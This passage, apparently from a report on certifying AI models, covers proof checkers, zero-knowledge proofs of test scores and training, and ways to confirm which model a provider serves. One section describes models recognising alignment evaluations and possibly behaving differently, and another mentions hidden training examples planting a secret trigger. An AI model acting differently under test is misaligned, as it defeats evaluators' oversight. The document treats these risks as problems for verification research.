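*Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (Necula and Rahul, 2001) shrinks certificates by replacing the proof checker with a simple theorem prover. When several rules could apply, the prover chooses one by reading the next few bits of a string called an oracle. Two bits are enough to choose among four rules, and no bits are needed if only one rule fits. A wrong oracle can make the prover fail, but it can't make it prove something false. For machine code compiled from Java, the oracles were 15% of the size of the code and less than a tenth of the size of the proofs they replaced. The method worked for programs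 of up to 100,000 lines.

Appel and colleagues accepted larger proofs to keep the checker simple. They stored each proof as a graph in which every expression appears once and later uses point back to it. Suppose a formula adds x to itself, then adds the result to itself, and so on for 30 additions. Written out in full, the formula contains about a billion copies of x, but the graph has only 31 entries. One sample proof, a set of lemmas about machine code, had 4.2 million entries. The checker took 9.4 seconds to type-check it on an ordinary PC of the time.

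The checker has only 803 lines of C. Appel and colleagues added 55 lines that do arithmetic because this avoided millions of lines of axioms for facts such as 456 + 25 = 481.

They also planned to send the general rules, with their proofs, only once, so that each new program would need only a short proof that uses those rules. An AI developer might be able to do something similar, with one large proof about a type of network and a smaller one for each new set of weights.

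### The size of a proof relative to the program

A proof's size depends heavily on what it proves. One of the best-known large examples is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that its code does what its specification requires. Langley (2026) recalls in *We have proof automation now* that seL4's engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and implementation.

| Proof or certificate | What it establishes | Size |
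| --- | --- | --- |
| Necula and Rahul's oracles | The code obeys Java's type rules | 15% of the machine code |
| Chen's certifying compiler | The code obeys certain safety rules | 36% of the code and data |
| The full proofs that the oracles replaced | The code obeys Java's type rules | More than 150% of the machine code |
| seL4 | The code does what its specification requires | More than 20 lines per line of C |
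| Marabou's reduced ACAS Xu proofs | The network's outputs stay within limits | Up to about 2,500 numbers per weight |

At 2,500 numbers per weight, a proof about a model with a trillion weights would be about 10 petabytes, compared with about 2 terabytes for the weights. A proof by cases would probably be even larger, because the number of cases tends to grow faster than the number of weights. A proof based on understanding the network could be far smaller.

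### The Riemann hypothesis as a certificate

Computers can already check very large proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *No. 035*, 2026).

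Lean source code omits many details of a proof, and Lean has to fill them in before its kernel can check it. For the Riemann Hypothesis proof, this took 21 hours on a powerful server, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. The resulting explicit proof is 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 gigabytes compressed. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes 15 seconds with 64 threads (parallel streams of work) and about 50 gigabytes of memory, while another, nanoda, took almost 28 minutes with 80 threads. A consumer who downloads the explicit proof can check it without repeating the 21-hour step.

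Five days after the release, other Anthropic researchers and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting unused code, but Jay reports that this would have removed only about 8%. The proof had to be rewritten to make it much shorter, unlike Marabou's proofs, which Isac and colleagues could shrink by deleting lemmas.

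The hypothesis says that all the interesting points where a certain function equals zero lie on one line. Another project used Lean to confirm this only up to a height of 100 million along the line. According to a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), that proof is 66 million lines long, excluding blank lines and documentation. Building it took more than 240,000 hours of processor time. The compact proof is less than a hundredth as long and covers every height.

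Proofs about neural networks could differ as much, depending on whether a model is safe for some general reason.

### Minutes and memory for Lean's library

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, is a good test of what checking costs on ordinary hardware. Its explicit proofs take up 5.9 gigabytes. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* compares dozens of checkers on it, including these:

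| Checker | Written in | Processor time | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nano-lean | Rust | 63 seconds | 5.0 GB |
| kefir | Rust | 5.7 minutes | 2.5 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB |
| con-leche | Lean | 17.0 minutes | 4.9 GB |
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| tenet-hs | Haskell | 53.5 minutes | 11.5 GB |

The Lean Kernel Arena calculates these times from the number of instructions each checker executes, assuming 6 billion per second, so they don't include any speedup from running on several processors at once. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche needs only about 100 seconds with eight threads.

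An ordinary laptop could therefore check the whole library. At nano-lean's speed, one processor would need more than three years to check 10 petabytes, but a thousand processors could finish in just over a day if the work divides evenly. This estimate is rough because a Lean proof and a list of multipliers aren't directly comparable, but it suggests that a large auditor could manage the checking, and that finding and storing such a proof would be harder.

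### Short certificates for long calculations

A succinct cryptographic proof stays small even if the calculation it proves is very long. The producer runs a program, records every intermediate value and finds a polynomial (a formula such as x³ − 2x) whose values match the record. The program's rules become equations that the polynomial must satisfy. The producer commits to the polynomial by publishing a fingerprint of it, and only afterwards learns the random point at which the checker will test the equations.

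Testing one random point can be enough because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is about a million and there are 2^128 points to choose from, a false equation has at most about a 2^−108 chance of passing. A record a thousand times longer raises this bound to about 2^−98, and the checker still tests one point.

The checker also needs evidence that the values it receives match the fingerprint. In some schemes this evidence has a fixed size, and in others it grows very slowly with the length of the record. The producer's work grows at least in proportion to the record's length, and usually takes many times as much computation as running the program alone.

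A developer could use this method to spare the consumer from downloading gigabytes of formal proof. The developer would run a proof checker on the full proof and send only a short cryptographic proof that the checker accepted it.

Complexity theorists showed around 1990 that a producer can convince a checker of any true claim in coNP with short messages if the checker can ask random questions and accept a tiny risk of error. But the producer may need exponential time to work out the answers. This result doesn't contradict the argument about NP and coNP, which assumes a checker that never makes a mistake.

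The claims about training, test scores and identity avoid this problem because they are about calculations that the developer has already done. The record of the calculation is a proof, but for a training run it would be far too long to send. A succinct proof could be short enough to send instead.

### The cost of reading the claim

Someone still has to read what the certificate claims. In Lean, the definition of the Riemann hypothesis is two lines long, but it relies on many other definitions. The statements of the five theorems that Alpöge proved, with everything they depend on, take up 351 megabytes, not counting the theorems' proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities could rely on a definition that experts had already examined, and used two programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. A new claim about an AI model would not have had this scrutiny. Xena's *…and the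 proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody has done them systematically.

Appel and colleagues' specification was longer than their checker. It took 1,865 lines to define the logic, the processor and what counts as safe. Twelf could have generated a fully explicit version automatically, but it would have been 11,000 lines long. They rewrote the specification by hand instead because people had to be able to read it.

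| Cost | Who bears it | Ordinary formal proof | Succinct cryptographic proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Producer | Can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units | The same search if the claim needs one, plus many times the cost of the calculation |
| Sending | Producer and consumer | From a few hundred bytes for a packet filter to 7.7 GB for the Riemann hypothesis | Small, and grows slowly or not at all |
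| Checking | Consumer | Minutes for the largest Lean proofs, on a large server | Usually a tiny fraction of the original calculation |
| Reading the claim | Consumer's experts | Two lines for the Riemann hypothesis, plus the definitions behind it; 1,865 lines for machine code | The same, plus the exact program that the producer ran |

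## Cryptographic proofs about training and test results

The fourth premise is that a buyer can check a proof about a model without access to its weights. Cryptography makes this possible for claims about test scores and training, but producing the proofs takes a lot of computation, and a proved claim may provide little evidence about the model's safety.

To support a claim about training or test results, the developer commits to the weights, writes the calculation as equations, and proves that the committed weights satisfy them. The buyer then checks the proof. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the buyer learns that the claim is true and nothing else about the weights.

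### Committing to the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and nobody knows how to find two files that give the same number. A developer who publishes the hash of a model's weights can't later swap in different weights. Adding random digits to the file before hashing it stops outsiders from using the hash to test guesses about the file's contents.

A Merkle tree lets the developer prove the value of one weight without revealing the whole file, which would be necessary with a plain hash. The developer hashes each weight, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. To prove a weight's value, the developer reveals it along with the neighbouring hash at each level, which is about 30 hashes for a billion weights. The checker combines these with the hash of the weight and compares the result with the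 root.

Many zero-knowledge systems use a polynomial commitment instead. The developer treats the weights as values of a polynomial and can prove what the polynomial equals at any point without revealing the individual weights.

### Turning the calculation into equations

Suppose a unit in the network has weights 2 and 3 and inputs 4 and 1, so the sum is 8 + 3 = 11. The developer can prove this with a method called sumcheck:

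1. The developer draws a straight line through the weights, W(X) = 2 + X, which is 2 at X = 0 and 3 at X = 1. The line through the inputs is A(X) = 4 − 3X.
2. The developer multiplies the two lines and sends the result, p(X) = 8 − 2X − 3X².
3. The checker confirms that p(0) + p(1) = 8 + 3 = 11.
4. The checker picks a random X, say 5, and calculates that p(5) = −77.
5. The developer uses the commitment to prove that W(5) = 7. The checker knows the inputs, so it can calculate that A(5) = −11. Since 7 × −11 = −77, it accepts.

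A developer who falsely claims the sum is 12 has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, such as 8 − X − 3X². At X = 5 this gives −72 instead of −77, so the checker rejects it. The false polynomial matches the true one only at X = 0, and real systems choose X from such an enormous range that they are very unlikely to pick 0.

These messages would reveal the weights, since p(0) is 8 and the first input is 4. Zero-knowledge versions mask the messages with random numbers.

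*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a billion terms need only 30 rounds. The proof works backwards through the network, turning a claim about each layer's output into a claim about the layer before it. For functions that are hard to write as sums and products, the developer proves that every pair of input and output in the calculation appears in a public lookup table of correct pairs.

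In this form, the checker has to be online to send its random numbers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, in which the developer gets each "random" number by hashing all the messages so far. The developer can't easily tailor the messages to the number, because changing them also changes the number. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check at any time.

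Producing the proof is slow, partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to cover every intermediate result. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total and fits on one graphics processor (GPU) only because the software handles one layer at a time.

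### Proving a test score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the test-score claim. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on every question, and proves that weights with this hash produced each answer. Anyone can then check the proofs and mark the answers.

Publishing all the answers also lets outsiders look for problems that the test wasn't designed to find, such as a face-recognition system that works worse for women. But a competitor could train a copy of the model on the answers. The developer can keep the answers secret by adding another proof, which shows only that the marks average to the published score. The proof must then also cover the marking program. This is easy for multiple-choice questions but much harder for a programming test, where the marking program has to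 run the code that the model wrote.

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to check | Proof size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple digit classifier | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 kB |
| Small convolutional image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 kB |
| Small LSTM (an older design for sequences) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 kB |
| Face generator | 1.07 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB |
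| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB |

Each word fragment from the language model needed a separate proof, which took about 46 minutes. A test with 100 answers of 100 fragments would need 10,000 proofs, which would take 322 days on one machine, although many machines could share the work. Producing the proofs also required a 219-gigabyte file, even though the model had only 250,000 weights.

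### Scores for larger language models

Newer systems handle much larger models. The table combines figures from Xia and colleagues with one from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The hardware and precision differ a lot, so the times are not directly comparable.

| System | Language model | Time to prove | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 s to process a text of 2,048 fragments | One GPU |
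| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion | 150 s per fragment | One processor core |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 0.7–0.9 s per fragment | Server without a GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.02 s per fragment | One GPU |

With zkLLM, one GPU would need about nine days to prove the results of a multiple-choice test of 1,000 questions, each up to 2,048 fragments long. A large developer could easily afford that. Anchuri and colleagues report that a zkLLM proof for a model with 7 billion weights was 183 kB and took 2.4 seconds to check.

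Attestable's figure is by far the best, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* pointed out that by 12 August 2026 Attestable had not said which proof system it used. Nobody outside the company could therefore check whether the system was sound.

A developer who knows the questions in advance can train a model to answer them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the auditor choose the test texts only after the developer has committed to the model's weights. The auditor decides how to calculate the score before that commitment. The developer then proves the score of the committed weights on the chosen texts. The score is usually the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts each next fragment of text. The auditor can also compare the loss on texts about two groups of people, or look for an unusually low loss on one passage, which suggests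 that the model has memorised it.

For a text of 512 fragments, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes. The times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, on synthetic data, so a complete proof may take longer. The commitment takes roughly two minutes per billion weights. At that rate, one GPU would need about a day and a half for a trillion weights, but the developer does this only once per model.

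(The "PoT" stands for "proof of training", which is misleading, because the proof shows how well the finished model does and not how the developer trained it.)

### Rounding

Most of these systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one the model normally performs. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, while proof systems use whole numbers. The developer therefore multiplies the weights by a scale factor, rounds them, and proves the score of this rounded copy. The two versions usually score almost the same, but the certificate applies only to the rounded copy.

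Proving the floating-point version directly is difficult because the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs often change the order from one run to the next.

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, describe a theoretical method in which the developer and the checker both calculate approximately. The checker accepts the claimed output if it is very close to the exact mathematical answer, and almost always rejects it if the error exceeds a chosen limit. Each check has to tolerate small errors, so a dishonest developer could shrink a large error a little in every round until it disappears. To prevent this, Das and colleagues choose the random points from a circle in the complex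 plane, where they can limit how much an error shrinks, and set the tolerances by working backwards from the input layer. They prove that the method works but have not tested it on a neural network.

### Proving how a model was trained

Training is harder to prove than a test score, because the proof also has to cover the adjustments to the weights, over many thousands of steps. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, did it for small models with a system called ZKAudit:

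1. The developer commits to every example in the training data.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the examples.
3. For each batch of examples, the developer proves that the old weights and the batch lead to the new weights.
4. The developer publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

The proofs form a chain from the starting weights to the finished model, so the developer can't add an undeclared book halfway through. The public random numbers also prevent the developer from hiding data in the order of the examples. The starting weights must be random or come from a public model, whose training data may already have included the book.

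Rounding matters more in training than in testing, because many adjustments are tiny and would disappear if the system always rounded down. ZKAudit rounds to the nearest whole number instead. To prove that b is a/c rounded this way, the developer shows that 2a + c = 2cb + r for some r with 0 ≤ r < 2c. For 7/2, this gives 16 = 4 × 4 + 0, so b = 4. On one image classifier, rounding to the nearest instead of down raised accuracy from 59.1% to 70.4%.

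For an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights, proving one training step on one picture took 328 seconds at the highest precision. The proof was 9 kB and took 10 milliseconds to check. The trained models were almost as accurate as ordinary ones, with 79.7% accuracy instead of 80.4% on a set of flower pictures, for example.

Once the developer has committed to the data, outsiders can ask questions about it. A photographer could ask whether the training set contained her picture, and the developer could prove that no training image resembles it by some agreed measure. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of such an audit at $108 for the 1,020 flower pictures. The answer depends on the measure of resemblance, which may miss a heavily cropped copy. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect harmful examples that somebody has planted in the data.

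Cryptographic proofs now exist for fine-tuning language models, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers a popular method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving one training step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slower rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take about three days to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds rules about the data, such as a limit on how much may come from one source, and the proof fails if the developer breaks them.

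### A proposal for frontier training runs

Proving every step of a frontier training run would cost far more than the run itself. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) estimate that proving one full training step of Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion weights, would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, compared with about $100 million for the training itself. They propose proving only a sample of steps, which the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the results.

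Before training, the developer writes an exact specification of one training step, then publishes one fingerprint that covers the specification, the data and the starting weights. The specification stays secret, so this design hides the architecture, which ZKAudit does not. The auditor picks random examples from the data, and the developer proves one complete step on them to show that it can carry out the specification.

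During training, the GPUs hash six tables of intermediate results for each layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes. The hashes alone would not prove much, because the developer could make up consistent results for a run that never took place. The auditor therefore attaches devices to the cables between the servers to hash the data that passes through.

The auditor later picks a step and some random entries in its tables. The developer reloads the weights from that step, repeats the calculation and proves that the entries match the specification, the published fingerprints and, where they apply, the network records. The repeated calculation has to match the original exactly, so the GPUs must always add numbers in the same order. The proof can then check the floating-point operations themselves, so the developer doesn't need a rounded copy.

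| Item | Estimated cost for a $100 million run |
| --- | --- |
| Making the GPUs add in a fixed order | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Hashing results during training | $0.5–1.5 million |
| Proofs about sampled steps | $0.3 million |

The first estimate comes from measurements on eight GPUs training a model with 7 billion weights, where the fixed order slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. Some ways of dividing a larger model among GPUs would slow training further. The estimate for the proofs assumes that each GPU can handle a million equations per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic.

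Sampling is good at finding large violations but can miss small ones. If the auditor checks 4,605 random entries in a table and 1% of the table is wrong, the chance of missing every error is about 10^−20. If only 0.01% is wrong, the chance is 63%. Sampling steps has the same weakness. The proposed budget allows ten full-step proofs, so if the developer tampers with 100 of the 100,000 steps, the chance that any of the proofs covers a tampered step is only about 1%. The budget also allows 10,000 smaller checks. About ten of these would fall on tampered steps, but each covers just one operation.

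The design is therefore most convincing for rules about the size of a training run. A developer who secretly trains on twice the declared amount of data has a 99% chance of failing at least one of seven random checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an auditor could check a limit on total computation for only $15,000 to $25,000. A few hundred hidden examples would be much harder to find and might be enough to give a model a secret trigger for harmful behaviour.

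Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype would take about three years, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the part of training that calculates how to adjust the model, using exact floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has done this for a language model of any useful size, and if it is impossible, the team would have to redesign the whole protocol. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that send each word fragment to a few specialised parts of the network, as many of the largest do. Even honest developers would fail some checks, because hardware faults silently corrupt an estimated 100 to 1,000 results in a run of this size, and dishonest developers could blame their own failed checks on such faults.

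### Certificates that users check against their own data

A hospital may not care how a developer trained a model if the model is right for the hospital's patients. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) offers a certificate for claims like "this model is right for these patients." It works for algorithms that learn only from averages, such as the share of patients over 60 with high blood pressure who had a stroke. Which average the algorithm uses next may depend on the earlier results.

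The certificate is the list of answers. The hospital runs the algorithm using the listed answers instead of computing them from data. This shows which queries the algorithm makes and whether it produces the published model. The hospital then compares all the answers with averages from its own patients. If they are close enough, the model is as valid for those patients as if the hospital had correctly run the algorithm on a large set of its own data. This holds even if the developer lied about its data or used patients from another country.

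The hospital needs less data because it has the full list of questions before it looks at its data. The amount it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. When each question depends on the previous answers, the algorithm can end up fitting quirks of one data set, and the best known methods need an amount of data that grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. For a million questions, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. The hospital can also do the check in a way that protects its patients' privacy.

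Ngo and Kim prove this for all algorithms of this type that use no random numbers, and for those that draw random numbers in a small, fixed number of batches. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can take this form. For large networks, though, the method has serious drawbacks:

- The hospital has to repeat the algorithm's calculation, so the check takes about as much computing as the original.
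- Gradient descent asks for at least one average per weight at every step. A network with 3.5 million weights and 1,000 training steps would need a certificate with 3.5 billion answers.
- The developer has to publish the model.

The method therefore suits a small statistical model, such as a public formula for stroke risk, much better than a closed language model. It doesn't help with the fourth premise, but it avoids a weakness of ZKAudit, whose proof can be valid even if the model was trained on unsuitable data.

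### Why a proved score is not proof of safety

A dangerous model can have a valid certificate. Suppose a developer proves that a model refused 490 of 500 requests for help with a crime. If all 500 requests were blunt, the score is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a user who asks for the same help as part of a novel. South and colleagues accept that a proved score is only as useful as the test, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a score as a broader guarantee of safety.

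The developer may also have trained the model on the test. If the auditor chooses the questions after the commitment, the developer can't train on those questions but can still train on many others of the same kind. A proof in the style of ZKAudit could show that the test questions are not in the training data, though it might miss reworded copies.

A more serious problem is that the model may recognise the test. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which diesel cars changed how their engines ran when they detected a laboratory test. A cryptographic proof of the laboratory readings would have been correct, but cars running the same software would still have polluted on the road. Language models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release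 version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This does not mean that the model behaved better as a result, but a certificate can't rule that out because it covers only the inputs in the test.

Better cryptography can't fix any of this, since the proof is already correct. The auditor needs better tests, or a different kind of evidence.

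Proofs solve the narrower problem of misreporting. With a proof, the developer can't invent a score, run the test on a stronger model than the one it committed to, or correct a few answers. The developer could still run 20 tests and publish the best result, so the auditor has to choose the tests and insist on seeing every score.

Secrecy also becomes a weaker excuse for refusing an audit, because the auditor never sees the weights. But the auditor's questions are not kept secret from the developer, who has to run the model on them. An auditor with a confidential set of questions about biological weapons, for example, would have to reveal them and might not be able to use them again.

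South and colleagues suggest that a developer could deliver a model's answers immediately and prove them later, or only when someone challenges them. A developer could likewise publish the commitment and the test score on the day of release, keep the files, and produce the proof only if a regulator or a court asks for it.

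## Showing that the certified model is the one in use

The fifth premise is that the model the consumer checked is the model that runs. A user of a closed model sees only its text, so many substitutions are hard to notice. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money: switch to a smaller model at busy times, round the weights more coarsely, skip layers, drop the start of a long conversation, cut the reasoning short, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. A provider could also show auditors a well-behaved model and serve everyone else a different one.

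Providers can already give fairly good evidence, with little overhead, that they haven't swapped the certified model for a different one. Ruling out small changes to the model takes much more overhead. Customers can't do much without the provider's help. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, examined 50 defences for AI services and found no cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider that a customer could adopt alone.

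### What a change does to a certificate

In the identity formula M(W, x, r) = y, a provider can change the weights W, the input x, or how the computer carries out the calculation M.

| Change | What differs | What still applies | What needs a new proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | The training certificate, up to the point where fine-tuning began | The extra training steps and every claim about outputs |
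| Reduced-precision copy | The weights and the arithmetic | The training certificate, if the developer proves that the copy is a rounding of the original | Test scores and robustness |
| New system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's text) | The input | The training certificate and claims proved for all inputs | Test scores |
| Added tools | The input, and what an output can do | The same as for a new system prompt | Test scores and claims about the whole system's actions |
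| Routing between models | Which weights answer | Everything, but only for answers from the certified model | Claims about the other models, and which model gave each answer |
| Different order of addition | The last digits of each result | The training certificate and claims with a margin larger than the rounding error | Claims that depend on exact outputs |

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot without changing its weights much. Anchuri and colleagues found that the weights of the base Llama-2-7B and the version fine-tuned for chat differed by only about 5% on average. Adding a safety margin to the old certificate is unlikely to make it cover the fine-tuned model, because known bounds on how a difference grows from layer to layer, such as BlockCert's, are far too loose.

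Rounding can also change what a model writes. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) used a whole-number version of TinyLlama for its proofs. The first attempt kept only 12 bits for the values passed between layers, and the model wrote nonsense. With about 24 bits it worked, but its first choice for the next word fragment matched the floating-point model's only about 85% of the time. A developer could have published a valid fingerprint for either version.

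A fingerprint of the weights stays the same when the system prompt changes. Song therefore uses a single fingerprint for the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and the rule for picking words. If an auditor tests that whole bundle, any later change to the prompt produces a fingerprint that doesn't match the tested one. Tools are harder to cover because nobody can commit in advance to what a web page will contain, and Song's method does not establish that tool results are true.

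### Four ways to check which model answered

| Method | What the provider does | Extra cost | What the user has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full proof | Proves the entire calculation behind each answer | About 70 to 95 times the original calculation for FlashProve | The proof system |
| Sampled proof | Commits to the entire calculation, then proves or reveals random parts of it | From about 1% to far more than the original calculation | The proof system or statistical test, and the random choice |
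| Refereed delegation | Does the same job as at least one other provider | At least one more run, plus the cost of making results match exactly | At least one of the providers |
| Hardware attestation | Uses a server with a chip that signs a record of the software and data | Little or none | The chip maker |

The user also has to know that the fingerprint belongs to the model the auditor tested. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment fixes particular weights, not the name under which a provider sells them.

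### Full proofs

In a full proof, the provider shows that running the committed weights on the user's text gives the answer. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per word fragment for a model with 32 billion weights, or about 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 fragments. This is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because Sable ran on a better GPU. FlashProve is about as fast as Sable, and its proofs are zero-knowledge, which Sable's are not.

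Most full proofs cover only a whole-number copy of the model. If the copy and the floating-point original produce different words, even an honest provider can't prove its answer. Song adds that these failures leak information. Whether a proof exists depends on hidden values inside the model, so an outsider could send many questions and learn something by seeing which proofs fail. The provider could serve the whole-number copy to everyone, but would have to rebuild its service around the proof system.

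### Checking random parts of an answer

Anchuri and colleagues replace the full proof with a spot check:

1. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights.
2. With each answer, it sends a fingerprint of the outputs of all the units in the network.
3. The user picks a random unit in the last layer. The provider reveals that unit's output, its weights and the outputs of the units that feed it, and the user repeats the sum.
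4. The user picks one of those feeding units at random and does the same, layer by layer, back to the input.

Checking a whole path works better than checking one random unit. In the experiments, two different models often behaved almost identically in the early layers and differed mainly in the later ones, so a single check could easily fall in an early layer and miss the difference.

For Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the calculation, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. The spot-check proof is about 3.4 megabytes and takes 12 milliseconds to check. The method could distinguish the chat model from the base model. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge calculations, but none came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks.

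These results are good evidence that the provider didn't run a different model, but much weaker evidence that it didn't tamper with the certified one, because a provider that alters a single unit in a layer of 4,096 has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting caught on each path. The method also reveals some of the weights and requires the provider to publish the network's architecture, which many developers would refuse to do.

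Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report another lightweight method in *TensorCommitments*, which adds 0.97% to LLaMA2's running time and takes the user 0.12% of that time to check. They measured the method's resistance to attacks designed to fool it, which is useful but doesn't rule out attacks that nobody has tried.

Lim and Yong use cryptographic proofs for the random parts. They divide the calculation into sections and commit to the values at every boundary. For Llama-2-70B, there were 163 sections. Proving the first, the last and three random sections in between took the provider 21 minutes, and checking the proofs took 46 seconds. If only one of the other 161 sections is false, an audit has a 3 in 161 (1.9%) chance of picking it. A 95% chance of catching this kind of cheating would require 160 independent audits.

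The provider must not be able to influence which parts the user checks. If the choice depends only on the provider's commitment, a cheating provider can keep making new commitments until the parts selected for checking don't include the false one. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore recommend that an outside source make the random choice after the provider has registered one commitment for the request.

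Song's system guards against such retries by checking more samples, in three groups of 105. A provider that cheats on half of a group has a 2^−105 chance of passing all 105 checks, and 2^64 secret retries would raise this to only about 2^−41. Unlike most full proofs, the method works with the floating-point model that the provider actually serves. But it is still slow, and a proof with 153 samples for a model with 600 million weights took 450 seconds on a GPU.

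The default threshold in Song's system would also let a provider skip almost half of the computation, or take almost half of the words from another model, in every answer without getting caught. Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof. Song argues that realistic cost-cutting causes widespread errors, since a cheaper model makes every part of the calculation wrong. This argument is reasonable for a customer worried about paying too much, but less so for one worried about safety. A few altered words can put a security flaw into a program, and Song excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

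### Checking 300 answers out of billions

An auditor can also save work by checking only a random sample of the answers. Suppose 1% of a provider's answers come from another model, and a check always detects this. The chance that 300 random checks all land on genuine answers is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. If only 0.1% of the answers come from another model, the auditor has a 26% chance of catching one with 300 checks and needs about 3,000 to reach 95%.

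The number of checks doesn't depend on how many answers the provider gives. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed for a model with 13 billion weights, one GPU can prove about 108 answers a day, so three GPUs could handle 300 checks a day. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take only ten times as long. This may be optimistic, but even if each proof took 100 times as long, 300 daily checks would need about 300 of the 200,000 GPUs.

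The provider has to commit to every answer before it knows which ones the auditor will check. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the server records the model's scores each time the model chooses a word or part of a word, which takes about 1 kilobyte each time. The server sends the user a commitment to these scores with the answer, and later produces proofs for the requests that the auditor selects. The selection should include ordinary users' requests, because a provider that can recognise the auditor's own requests could use the certified model only for those.

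The 95% figure also assumes that each check is reliable. If the auditor instead proves only three of 161 sections for each answer, and the provider confines each lie to a single section, the chance that 300 checks catch a lie falls to about 5%.

Even a reliable check covers only the provider's answers as a whole. It makes regularly substituting another model risky, which may be enough to deter a company with a reputation to lose. A hospital that relies on one particular answer would still want proof that the certified model produced it.

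### Two providers and a referee

In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025), two or more providers do the same job, and a referee gets involved only if their results differ. The referee has to repeat only a tiny part of the work, so the customer can be the referee, using an ordinary computer.

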